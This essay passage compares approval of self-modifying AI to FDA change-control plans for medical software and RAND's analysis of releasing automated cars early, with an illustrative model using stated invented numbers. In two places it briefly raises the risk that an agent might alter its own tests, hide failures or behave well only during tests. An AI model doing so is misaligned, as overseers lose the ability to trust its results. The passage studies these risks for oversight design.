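For example, the maker of a program that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a set of 2,000 scans not used in training. A version that met this standard could go into use at once. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours, would still need a new review.

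In effect, the FDA approves the plan for testing updates instead of each update. This saves time, but a mistake in the plan can affect every later update. If the 2,000 scans included too few children, each new version could pass while missing bleeds in children. A fixed minimum standard does at least prevent bio-creep below that level.

Developers could use similar plans for routine self-modifications, such as updating an agent's list of software commands. The plan would name the allowed changes, the tests and the conditions for returning to the old version. Plans are less suitable when an agent can invent kinds of changes that nobody foresaw. The maker of a medical device chooses the update and runs the test, but an agent that proposes its own changes might be able to alter the test. Medical software also usually does one defined job and leaves the final decision to a doctor, which limits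 the harm it can do, while an agent with access to many other systems may have no such limit.

### When automated cars are safe enough

People may die while regulators wait for automated cars to become safer, because human drivers also crash. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the research organisation RAND, quotes the safety official Mark Rosekind, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the previous year. In a 2017 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

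Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* describes a study that simulated 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. It could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years.

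This result follows partly from how the comparison is set up. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from the first day, and RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* notes that early release also lets the cars improve sooner. Waiting can therefore save more lives only if it has some other advantage.

A simpler model with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose human drivers would cause 35,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving, and automated cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after release. The automated cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve by four percentage points a year until they are 90% safer. All of them receive the latest software. If regulators delay release for 15 years, laboratory work makes the cars 75% safer than human drivers by then, and they spread and improve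 at the same rates afterward.

| Scenario | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Release now | 250,000 |
| Release now, but no improvement until laboratory work catches up after 15 years | 221,000 |
| Release now, but the cars are actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first | 211,000 |
| Wait 15 years | 75,000 |
| Release now, but a public backlash leads to a ban from year 6 to year 20 | 37,000 |

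Learning from use matters less here than having many automated cars on the road when the better software arrives. Even in the third scenario, in which regulators misjudge the cars, there are only about 200 extra deaths in the first three years, because few people have the cars yet.

A backlash is a much greater danger. In the last row, the cars return after the ban 90% safer than human drivers but have to win customers from scratch, and early release saves fewer lives than waiting. Early release is still better on average in this model unless the chance of such a ban is above 82%. That threshold would be lower if the ban lasted longer or if waiting took less than 15 years.

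The case for early release also assumes that someone can tell when the cars are 10% safer. In the United States, human drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At the 5% significance level with 80% power, it takes about 50 billion miles of automated driving to show a 10% reduction in that rate, but only about 660 million to show a 75% reduction. A fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need about 200 years to cover the first distance and less than three to cover the second. A rule that releases cars when they are 10% safer is therefore much harder to apply using deaths alone than one that waits until they are 75% safer.

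Less serious crashes happen far more often, so they can provide evidence sooner. But a car that prevents many minor collisions may not prevent deaths to the same extent. A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads in similar weather, since a fleet that operates mainly in sunny cities faces easier conditions than the average driver. After each major software update, miles driven by the old version may not count as evidence about the new one. An operator who tests a frequently changing agent has the same problem.

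Automated cars also resemble self-modifying AI in that one software update can reach the whole fleet, and pedestrians bear some of the risk without having chosen to use the cars. But an ordinary crash harms a limited number of people, and outsiders can usually tell that it happened. A car can do little to affect how many crashes are counted, while a software agent might hide a failure or behave well only during tests. A fault that affected every car on the same day, or let an attacker control them, would be closer to the unrecoverable errors that justify stricter approval.

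Like Bostrom's timing model, RAND's argument for early release depends on how dangerous the status quo is. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, so the argument applies best to self-modifications that replace a similarly harmful version, such as an urgent fix for a system that is already giving patients the wrong dose.
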